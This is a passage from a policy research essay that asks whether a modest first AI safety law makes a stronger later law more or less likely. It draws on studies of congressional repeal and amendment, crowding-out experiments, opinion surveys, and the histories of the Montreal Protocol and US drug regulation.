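Municipalities that won one referendum and then held another tended to ask for more money, and the later measures usually passed. This is weak evidence that a first step leads to a bigger one, because only 351 of the 1,031 municipalities held more than one referendum, and those were probably the places keenest on preserving land. A more basic difference from regulation is that a town needs a new vote to buy more land once it has spent a bond's proceeds, while a safety rule stays in force without one. Supporters of a weak AI rule therefore have no similar occasion to return to the legislature unless the law contains a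 sunset clause or a required review.

### How often Congress repeals its laws

No government publication lists the major laws that Congress has repealed. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead therefore compiled their own list for 1877 to 2012 from old newspapers, reference books and other historical texts. They then applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live with a disease, to estimate how long laws last before repeal and which conditions raise the risk of repeal.

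Repeals turn out to be unusually hard to pass. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill that members of Congress introduced over a 60-year period as a new law, an amendment, a reauthorization, an appropriation or a repeal. Repeal bills were the least likely to pass either chamber, and also less likely to become law. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, gives three reasons:

- The sponsors of a new law can keep changing it, and trade votes on other bills, until they have a majority. A repeal simply restores the earlier policy, which leaves much less to bargain over.
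- After some years, people who benefit from the law will organize to defend it.
- The party that passed the law treats it as part of its reputation. It will resist repeal even if the law is defective, and the American system favors whoever wants to block a change.

Repeal is most likely in the first ten years after a law passes, and the probability then drops sharply. If Congress passed a federal AI law in 2027, this pattern suggests that repeal would be most likely before about 2037. Those ten years may also be the easiest time to close large gaps in a law, but Ragusa and Birkhead studied repeals and have no data on closing gaps.

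Repeals also depend on which party is in power and how it got there. They are only slightly more likely when one party controls the whole government. It matters much more whether the majority votes together and has recently won power after a long time in the minority. Such a majority has built up a list of laws it wants to undo, and its members let their leaders push the list through.

The two conditions reinforce each other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades of mostly being in the minority, one standard deviation more party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, for example from 1% to about 3%. If a party had already controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

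Congress repealed several landmark laws between 1995 and 2000, including the national speed limit and Glass-Steagall, a 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Glass-Steagall was more than 60 years old, so Congress can still repeal a law that has lasted ten years. Ragusa and Birkhead also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Whether an AI law survives or is repealed would therefore be poor evidence of whether it reduces risk.

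Repeal is only one way to cut back a law. After the 2016 election, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act but reduced the penalty for having no health insurance to $0. Someone counting only repeals would miss that change.

Even the most prominent repeal campaigns have usually failed. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) identified three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. They relied partly on Ragusa and Birkhead's count of newspaper articles that mention both "Congress" and "repeal".

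| Measure | Adopted | Result of the repeal drive |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of alcohol | 1919 | Repealed in 1933 |
| Taft-Hartley Act on labor relations | 1947 | Full repeal failed in 1949; later attempts to remove one clause also failed |
| Affordable Care Act | 2010 | Repeal failed in 2017 |

Only the campaign to repeal Prohibition succeeded, and it took 14 years. The Taft-Hartley Act was itself a reaction against the Wagner Act of 1935, which had strengthened unions. It gave opponents of the Wagner Act much of what they wanted 12 years later, without repealing the earlier law. Mayhew and Yan conclude that "a congressional enactment can be just a first draft". They chose these cases because the conflicts were extreme, so most laws probably face less pressure.

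### Programs and agencies

Repeal is rare, but smaller changes are common. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked federal programs through later Congresses and challenged the idea that such programs never die. They studied all 2,059 programs created between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, including a 1% chance of ending outright. If those risks stay constant for ten years, they add up to the following:

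| Outcome after ten years | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Ended | About 10% |
| Still running, but altered | About 24% to 30% |
| Unaltered | About 60% to 66% |

Programs that lasted a decade became harder to change. Berry and Howell attribute this partly to the interest groups and officials that build up around a program. The timing matches Ragusa and Birkhead's ten-year window, although the two teams studied different things.

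Programs were at greater risk when the new Congress differed politically from the one that had created them. When the party that had held the majority lost an average of 10% of its seats, spending on programs fell by about 4%. Changes in spending show whether a program grew or shrank, which a count of alterations does not. But spending is a better measure for programs that pay out money than for safety rules, which can place heavy requirements on companies while costing the government little.

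Government agencies seem to be less durable than programs. Lewis (2002) found that by 1997 the American government had terminated 62% of the agencies created since 1946. A constant risk of 1% a year would end only about 40% of agencies in 50 years. As with programs, one of the main causes was that an agency's opponents gained power. In 1994, for instance, Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Department of the Interior, and after winning Congress they eliminated one of them, the Bureau of Mines.

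A policy doesn't always end when its agency is lost, because the agency's duties can pass to another body. For AI rules that rely on a small specialist office, the legal duties could remain after the staff who know how to enforce them are gone.

### Which laws Congress amends

Most changes to an AI rule will probably come through amendments. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress leaves some significant laws alone and soon changes others. They found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if, when it passed, different parties shared power or the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also affected the likelihood of amendment.

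According to Maltzman and Shipan, a strong and unified coalition can write a law that protects its preferred policy from later changes, while a diverse coalition has to compromise and its laws are less durable. This seems to conflict with Patashnik and Zelizer's expectation that laws passed narrowly on party lines will be vulnerable because the losing party keeps fighting. They could both be right if compromise laws are amended often but keep their main purpose, while party-line laws go unamended for years until their opponents win enough power to attack them.

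An amendment could strengthen or weaken a law. Maltzman and Shipan mention both possibilities, but they report the likelihood of amendment in general. If Congress passed a compromise AI law, their findings would suggest that it was likely to be amended, but not in which direction.

Maltzman and Shipan argue, in a research proposal reproduced on Grantome, that people who expect a law to be repealed or revised will avoid investing in compliance. If so, companies might comply less with an openly provisional AI rule than with a permanent one that imposes the same duties, and fewer companies would have a reason to defend the provisional rule. But a company that expects a stricter version might start preparing early.

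Gradual revision may also have become less common in Congress. Lewallen, in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, examined public laws from 1949 to 2022 and found that small changes in policy from one term to the next had declined. Lewallen attributes this to reforms in the 1990s that made Congress more partisan and gave majority party leaders more control. Supporters of a modest federal AI law who expect Congress to improve it a little every few years may be relying on a process that has weakened. But Lewallen measured Congress's overall output and did not follow individual laws.

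### Which way the changes go

The finding that laws last is weak evidence about whether they are strengthened or weakened. For example, two AI laws might each require 20 companies to publish safety plans. One legislature might later add a yearly audit, while the other exempts ten of the companies. The main measures in these studies would record both laws in almost the same way.

| Study | First law (audit added) | Second law (half the companies exempted) |
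|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | In force | In force |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Not repealed | Not repealed |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Amended | Amended |
| Berry and colleagues | Not terminated | Not terminated, though spending might fall |

To distinguish strengthening from weakening, researchers would have to read each amendment and code whether it made the law more or less demanding. Knill and other political scientists have developed measures of density and intensity that are suited to this.

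Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, classified proposed changes to the rules for initiatives and referendums in the United States by whether they restricted direct democracy or expanded it. Legislatures proposed an average of 2.2 restrictive amendments per two-year election cycle, or about 77 over the 70 years. They proposed roughly four restrictive amendments for each expansive one. Matsusaka describes this pattern as a continuous chipping away at direct democracy.

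Supporters of a weak AI rule should fear this pattern, in which a law stays on the books while legislators repeatedly try to narrow it. But legislators have an unusual personal interest in restricting initiatives and referendums, because these let voters bypass the legislature. AI companies have a comparable interest in narrowing AI rules, but they have to persuade legislators to act for them. In addition, the figures count proposals, many of which may have failed.

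The same forces that preserve a weak law can preserve its gaps. A proposal to close a gap is a policy that can pass or fail, and in Freitas-Groff's data about 60% of the proposals that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later. Legislators can reasonably expect a modest AI rule to survive in some form, especially once it is more than ten years old. These data do not show whether they should also expect it to become stronger, because none of the researchers in this group of studies followed a sample of partial rules and coded the direction of each later change.

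## Experiments on whether a modest measure reduces demand for a stronger one

An experiment can isolate how a first measure affects people's desire for a second one, which studies of old laws can't do. Researchers tell some people, chosen at random, about a modest measure and then ask everyone whether they want a stricter one. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers is probably due to the modest measure.

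A modest measure might reduce demand for further action because people think the problem is being dealt with. Researchers call this crowding out, and Dickens's "regulation fatigue" is a version of it among politicians. Alternatively, a modest measure might get people used to the idea that the problem needs action, which would make the next step easier.

Several experiments have found that a modest measure reduces demand for a stronger one, but the effect seems to depend on how complete the modest measure looks, how well people think it works and who would pay for the stronger one. Most of these experiments concern the environment, and none tested a binding safety rule.

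### Voluntary action by companies

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can head off strict regulation by adopting modest restraints of their own. The study surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and people who had signed an online petition about climate change.

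Participants first said whether the government should adopt a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then answered the same question supposing that every company in the industry had voluntarily agreed to do something milder, and again supposing that only half the companies had. Some participants read about a "deep" voluntary step and others about a "shallow" one. Malhotra and colleagues used six issues:

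| Strict government measure | Deep voluntary step | Shallow voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 50 miles per gallon | 40 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2014 | Label them from 2020 |
| Ban neonic insecticides | Train farmers, and stop selling to those whose crops attract bees | Train farmers |
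| Ban plastic food packaging | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds are at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the shallow steps hardly went beyond existing law. For instance, federal standards already required new cars and light trucks to average between 38 and 39 miles per gallon by 2020.

Modest voluntary programs nevertheless made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. Malhotra (2019) illustrated the size of the effect with simulations. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of simulated cases without voluntary action, 16% when every company took a shallow step, and 4% when every company took a deep one. So the shallow step gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of the deep one. The percentages count simulated cases, not people who changed their minds, and a small shift in opinion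 can reverse many cases when the two sides are closely matched.

How many companies took part mattered more than how much they did. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported that company action reduced demand for regulation only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they are slightly more cautious and describe the effect as strongest when all companies joined. Malhotra suggests that action by a whole industry looks like a true substitute for regulation, whereas action by half of it leaves an obvious gap.

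If this carries over to legislation, a weak law could reduce demand for a strong one more than a pledge would, because a law normally binds every company in its scope. An AI rule that covers all the well-known developers might look complete to voters even if its requirements are weak. A rule with an obvious gap, such as a famous company it doesn't cover, might leave more demand for a second law.

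Dana and Nadler (2019) reached a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which reports two studies of how corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs affect public support for laws that mandate them. They predicted in advance that people might think companies were already managing the problem, or might come to see it as one that needs regulation. They found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, although the effect differed with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill.

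The two results may be compatible because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already begun to do, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about measures that went much further. If supermarkets promise to sell only cage-free eggs, a law requiring cage-free eggs may look affordable and fair to the shops that kept their promise. The same promise could make a ban on egg farming look unnecessary. Voluntary safety frameworks at AI companies might likewise raise support for a law requiring such frameworks and lower support for a licensing system. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of law, so this explanation is a guess.

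Crowding out has also appeared outside domestic environmental policy. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) found it in public support for rules on companies' social and environmental conduct abroad.

### A cheap policy next to a costly one

Six experiments published in 2019 come closer to the case of a weak rule because the modest measure was a public policy. It was a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to decide. Households would get a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The stronger measure was a $40-per-ton tax on carbon emissions.

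In the first experiment, half the participants could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The tax was supported by 70% of the first group and 55% of the second.

Later experiments changed the wording, the order of the questions and the participants:

| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
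|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 72% | 63% |
| Wording that stressed the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| Costly wording, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| Same wording, but a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Tax question first or nudge question first | 61% | 43% |
| Same, among graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Same, in the final experiment | 70% | 60% |

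Taken individually, three of these differences (the second, third and last rows) were small enough to be due to chance. But the average effect across all the environmental comparisons was 0.3 standard deviations, well above its margin of error.

A retirement nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so the crowding out wasn't simply reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the energy nudge, which was about 86% either way. The crowding out also occurred among public policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy.

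Participants in the first experiment rated the tax as more painful than the nudge and about equally effective, although the tax would reduce emissions much more. The final experiment therefore tried to correct each impression. Support for the tax was 60% when people considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when they also learned that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, and to 73% when they learned that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes. Either piece of information removed the crowding out. Learning that the nudge's effect was small did not significantly reduce support for the nudge.

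This result is the most useful one for supporters of a weak AI rule who want a stronger one later. It suggests that they can admit the rule's limits without losing support for it, and that overselling it could prevent them from passing the stronger one. But the effect of a carbon policy is much easier to estimate honestly. Nobody can tell voters how much of the risk from advanced AI is removed by a duty to publish safety plans. Legislators who have just passed a law also have a reason to exaggerate what it does.

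### When people feel they have done enough

Seth Werfel, then a graduate student in political science, studied what happens when people think about their own efforts. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan encouraged its population to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and asked half of them to mark their energy-saving actions on a checklist. According to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues*, people who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect did not depend on their political ideology.

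Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. Werfel interprets this to mean that they felt they had done enough. This follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because people who save a lot of energy differ in other ways from people who save little.

The size of the reported effort also seemed to matter, since a checklist with a single very easy action had no effect. But just ticking a box to agree that recycling was important made people 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether the cause was people feeling morally good about themselves, and the results were inconclusive.

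An experiment in New Zealand, reported in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, produced a similar pattern among 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some of them first read about the importance of individual action on climate change, and this reduced their support for climate policy more than their support for biodiversity policy.

But *Moderating spillover*, a later challenge to this line of research, found that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. One condition for harm was that people read a description of the policy in which individuals, not industry, bore the costs. AI safety rules impose their most visible costs on a few large companies, so on this evidence they should be less prone to crowding out than a fuel tax. Opponents can make the costs seem to fall on individuals by arguing that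 users will face higher prices or slower progress.

The best test of crowding out in a real political contest found none. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured support for climate regulation through political donations and voting intentions. According to *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), the offer did not reduce support, and the estimates pointed to a modest increase. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. An earlier version of the paper, Kölbel, Ramelli and Vasileva (2023), used a representative Swiss sample of 2,051 people and reported results consistent with how people across the country actually voted and invested.

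Voters in a referendum campaign have usually heard arguments about the law, so a side issue may be less likely to change their views. Participants in the checklist and nudge experiments answered questions about taxes that were not about to go to a vote. Crowding out could therefore be strongest while the stronger measure is only an idea, and weaken once a campaign for it begins. The Swiss experiment also involved a private investment, which few people would mistake for a national climate policy.

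Supporters might avoid crowding out by presenting a small measure as part of something larger. Raimi's *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (2021) reviewed the evidence on household behavior and recommended describing each action as a step toward a higher goal. MultiState's description of SB 53 as "a small step" fits this advice. Such a description works only if it reaches voters, though, and a governor signing a bill may prefer to say the problem is solved.

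### The foot in the door

The main experimental support for the second prediction comes from research on persuasion. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, a researcher first makes a small request that most people accept, such as signing a petition, and later makes a larger one, such as volunteering for an afternoon. The researcher then compares their responses to the larger request with those of people who heard only that request.

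Making a small request first makes people only slightly more likely to accept a large one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and accepting the large one, even under the best conditions. A correlation of that size would result if 58.5% of people agreed after a small request and 41.5% agreed without one. The technique worked only for requests that benefit others. The delay between the two requests made no difference, which weakly suggests that a law passed years ago could still help build support for a stronger one, although experimenters seldom wait that long.

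The same meta-analysis covered the opposite technique, called the door in the face, which starts with a request so large that people refuse it and follows with a smaller one. Its effect was almost as strong, with a correlation of 0.15, but only when the second request came soon after the first. Campaigners who propose a strict bill to make a modest one look reasonable might therefore benefit within a single negotiation, but benefit less if the modest bill comes a year later.

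Neither result is likely to apply to voters. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies several psychological processes behind the first technique, including self-perception (people who agree to help conclude that they are the kind of person who helps), a wish to be consistent, and a sense of commitment. All three require a person to have done something, and a voter who reads that the legislature has passed an AI law has not.

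Legislators are a better fit because those who voted for a first AI law and defended it in public have taken a position they may want to keep. But that position might be "we should regulate AI" or it might be "this law strikes the right balance", and legislators who wanted to stay consistent with the second would vote against a stronger bill. The experiments don't show which position a legislator would keep, because people who sign a petition don't usually have to defend its exact terms.

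### What researchers have tested for AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about existing AI rules or company commitments changes their demand for stricter rules. The closest studies vary a different factor or measure a different outcome.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

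Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that emphasized safety than one that emphasized innovation. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large and varied by country. Participants in the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When participants rated proposals individually, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale.

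People who have to choose tend to prefer public rules to self-regulation, but only slightly. Company commitments might therefore satisfy some of them. The experiment didn't test this, because participants weren't told that companies had already acted.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests how company commitments might reduce demand for rules, although it is a correlational study and did not try to change people's attitudes. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of strong regulation, but this link became insignificant after accounting for how risky people thought AI was. A commitment that made AI seem safer might therefore weaken support for strong rules. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety.

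One experiment did vary whether safeguards existed. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest model they believed to have subjective experience. Some participants were told that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some that it had none, and the rest were told nothing about safeguards. Participants then said whether they supported the AI project. Support for a project differs from support for regulation, since someone could approve of a company's safeguards and still want a law requiring them.

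Company pledges on AI may crowd out less support for stronger measures than the pledges in Malhotra's experiments did. Malhotra and colleagues told participants to suppose that companies would do what they promised, but AI companies can't count on the public to assume this. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly for the companies' own benefit, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

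Researchers could test this directly at low cost by dividing participants into three groups. The first would read nothing about existing law. The second would read that the law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, and the third would also read that no official can use this law to stop the release of a dangerous model. All three groups would then say whether they support a licensing system. Lower support in the second group than in the first would indicate crowding out. If support recovered in the third group, it would probably be because people overestimate the existing law, as they did with the energy nudge. Asking everyone again a few months later would show whether any effects last.

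### From survey answers to legislation

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within a single survey, often minutes after people read about the modest measure, but legislators usually consider a second law years after the first. By then most people may have forgotten the first law, and any drop in support for a stronger one may have faded. But industry lobbyists can remind legislators of the existing law each time a new bill appears, so the effect could last longer in a legislature than among the public.

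Surveys also tell every respondent about the modest measure, while most voters will never hear of a state law on AI safety frameworks. Since officials and activists will hear of it, the findings on those groups in Malhotra and colleagues' research, and on the public policy graduates, are probably more relevant than the findings on ordinary voters.

Substituting a pledge for a law could bias the results in either direction. People may see a law as more final than a pledge, in which case a law would reduce demand for a stronger measure by more. But a survey can't reproduce policy feedback, so it can find that a weak measure reduces public demand even if the same measure, once enacted, would build an organized lobby for a stronger one.

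Even a large drop in support may not decide what legislators do. In Verasight's survey, 80% of adults favored letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. A 17-point drop, as large as the one among the public policy graduates, would still leave 63% in favor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. With support this high, company lobbying or a Senate vote is a more likely obstacle to a stronger law than public opposition.

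A weak rule could do more harm by making people see AI as a lower priority than by changing which policies they support. That would fit Freitas-Groff's explanation of why state policies last. Most of the experiments asked only whether people supported a stronger measure, but Werfel also asked about priorities. The people who had filled in the checklist said that saving energy and protecting the environment shouldn't be a top national priority.

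## Cases where a weak first rule was tightened

Governments have sometimes turned weak first rules into strong ones, taking anywhere from a few years to half a century. Well-known examples include the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, US drug law, and climate policy in California and Europe. Their histories can show who tightened the rules and how much the first rule helped.

### The Montreal Protocol

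The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no limits on any chemical. It dealt with research, cooperation and monitoring, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but only to freeze their use of halons.

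The parties began tightening these limits almost at once. In London in 1990 they aimed to phase out ozone-depleting substances by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They gave developing countries more time and created a fund to help them. Revisions in 1992, 1997 and 1999 changed the targets and added chemicals. In Kigali in 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, so the parties were partly correcting a side effect of the earlier limits.

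The Montreal Protocol has a fast procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already lists. The parties adopt an "adjustment", which binds all of them and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, under a clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. They try to reach consensus first, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries is enough. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1997 amendment needed at least 20 ratifications to take effect, according to a UN notice reproduced by Qanoon, while the adjustments from the same meeting needed none.

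Some adjustments were very small. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are milder substitutes for CFCs, and the protocol capped each developed country's use of them by a formula based partly on its past use of CFCs. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered a number in that formula from 3.1 to 2.8. They based this change on assessments that the protocol requires from expert panels, which review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. These regular reviews gave supporters of stricter limits repeated opportunities to ask for them.

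A fast procedure helps only if countries want to use it, and they were more willing to once substitutes made cuts cheaper. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) presents evidence that the protocol spurred work on these substitutes, challenging a common account that companies already had them in 1987 and governments agreed only to what was easy. The paper compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. According to an earlier version, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group after governments signed the protocol. A summary of the research attributes almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes to the treaty, and argues that the resulting fall in costs let governments set more ambitious goals.

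This is unusually good evidence that a partial rule made a stricter one easier to adopt, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. In the same years, scientists were establishing that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which would have encouraged research on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison molecules. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the science. The science also gave governments a separate reason to tighten the limits, though the 1987 protocol is probably why they could do so quickly and cheaply. The Vienna Convention's contribution to the 1987 cuts is harder to judge because the ozone hole was discovered between the two agreements.

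Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in a few ways. A small number of companies make the most capable models, as a small number made most CFCs. Governments also started negotiating about ozone while still uncertain whether there was a problem or how big it was, as DeSombre points out in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

The biggest difference is that a chemical company could sell its customers another coolant, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The nearest equivalent would be cheaper ways to make a model safe, or to check that it is. A rule could encourage companies to develop these, but probably only if it required results. The 1987 protocol required cuts, so a company that found a good substitute could expect to sell it. A duty to publish a safety plan creates much less demand for better safety methods, because a company can comply using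 the methods it already has.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so producers gained little by moving abroad. No AI law has comparable protection against relocation, and US state laws are particularly vulnerable to the argument that companies will leave.

### Drug law in the United States

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly banned adulteration and false labels, and it did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. Cavers, a law professor, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, an account of the law that replaced the 1906 act, that officials could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if it matched its stated strength and its label was accurate. The Supreme Court then weakened the 1906 act by ruling that it did not cover claims about what a drug could cure. In 1912 Congress banned claims that were "false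 and fraudulent", but this required prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive. A jury acquitted the producer of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes.

Congress amended the act only five times in its first 27 years. One amendment partly repaired the damage from the Supreme Court's ruling, and another deleted the words "and Labor" from an official's title. In 1932 the act would have looked like a clear case of lawmakers leaving a weak rule alone.

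The push for a new law came from inside the government. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the new Roosevelt administration, asked the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether the old law was adequate. FDA officials then supplied most of the ideas for a replacement, drawn from their experience enforcing the 1906 act. They also assembled an exhibit of dangerous or worthless products that were legal under the act. The exhibit included Banbar and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, according to FDA's *Part II*, the agency's history of the period. The 1906 act therefore contributed to its successor by creating a body of officials who knew where it failed.

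The bill took five years to pass. Cavers, who had helped to draft it, thought the industries could have fought it harder but feared losing their customers' goodwill and expected another campaign if they defeated it. They wanted a law narrow enough to leave their business practices alone but that the public would still accept as adequate. They were counting on the crowding out that researchers later found in experiments. They had some success. The bill lost its quality grades for food, and in 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA control even of advertising that affected health.

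The bill's supporters disagreed about whether to accept such compromises. Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, said the first round of changes had "emasculated" the bill. This view spread among liberal groups, and Cavers reports that they largely withheld their help when opponents demanded much more damaging changes. National women's organizations were also disappointed but worked harder for the bill. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (FDLI, 2018) describes their support as critical to protecting the bill's consumer provisions. Cavers admitted he was a biased judge, but the bill's later history supports the view that the first compromise was not fatal.

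In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked the product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The FDA tracked down almost all of the remaining stock, but it had the legal power to seize it only because the company had mislabeled the product an "elixir", which means a solution containing alcohol, instead of calling it a "solution".

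The disaster changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier versions, because none of them required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had worked within the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they occurred, and Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible. After the deaths, members of both chambers introduced bills requiring companies to submit evidence of safety first, and Congress added this requirement to the 1938 act.

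It is less clear that public anger forced Congress to act. The FDA's history credits a public outcry, and *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly trace new regulatory laws to tragedies. But Cavers, writing months after the act passed, said most of the public knew little or nothing about it. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page once in five years. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the 1938 and 1962 laws. By this account, newspapers paid limited attention to the poisonings until a government report highlighted the death of a young girl.

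Congress next tightened the law without any comparable disaster. According to FDA's *Part III*, it held hearings in the early 1950s and then passed laws on pesticide residues in 1954, food additives in 1958 and color additives in 1960 that required manufacturers to show these chemicals were safe. An agency and a determined committee chairman can therefore sometimes bring about the kind of change that people attribute to disasters.

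For drugs, though, a committee chairman's efforts were not enough to tighten the law. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought drugs were too expensive. A former drug company executive testified that some drugs did not work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that combined price measures with more power for the FDA, and the drug industry, the American Medical Association and many researchers opposed it. By June 1962 the Kennedy administration and the industry had produced a weaker alternative, and Kefauver's bill seemed to have failed.

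Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, had caused thousands of severe birth defects in other countries. The United States largely escaped because the 1938 act required the company to submit evidence of safety, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept sending the application back as inadequate. If she had done nothing for 60 days, the company could have started selling the drug. The act also let the company give thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation", and 17 affected babies were born in the United States. According to the historian John Swann, in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. In October both chambers unanimously passed a revised bill.

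| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Already in a bill before the disaster | Stronger ban on false claims about cures; control of cosmetics and medical devices | Proof that drugs work; tighter control of drug trials |
| Added after the disaster | Proof of safety before sale | Further safeguards that the FDA drafted in response to thalidomide |
| Lost before passage | FDA control of advertising; quality grades for food | Most measures to increase price competition |

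The 1962 law's central and best-known requirement, proof that drugs are effective, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster that got the law passed. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe. The effectiveness requirement was in the bill because of an investigation into prices. The law also gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising, 24 years after Congress had refused it, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. It made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs approved since 1938, so companies could not rely on having reached the market first. A disaster seems to help whichever bill is ready, and the people who wrote that bill decide much of what it contains.

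The 1938 act also helped cause the 1962 amendments. Without its requirement that companies apply before selling a new drug, Kelsey would have had no application to refuse, and the episode would not have exposed gaps in the procedure. The link between the 1906 and 1938 acts is weaker, because the 1938 act took a new administration as well as experienced officials, and came after a generation in which little changed.

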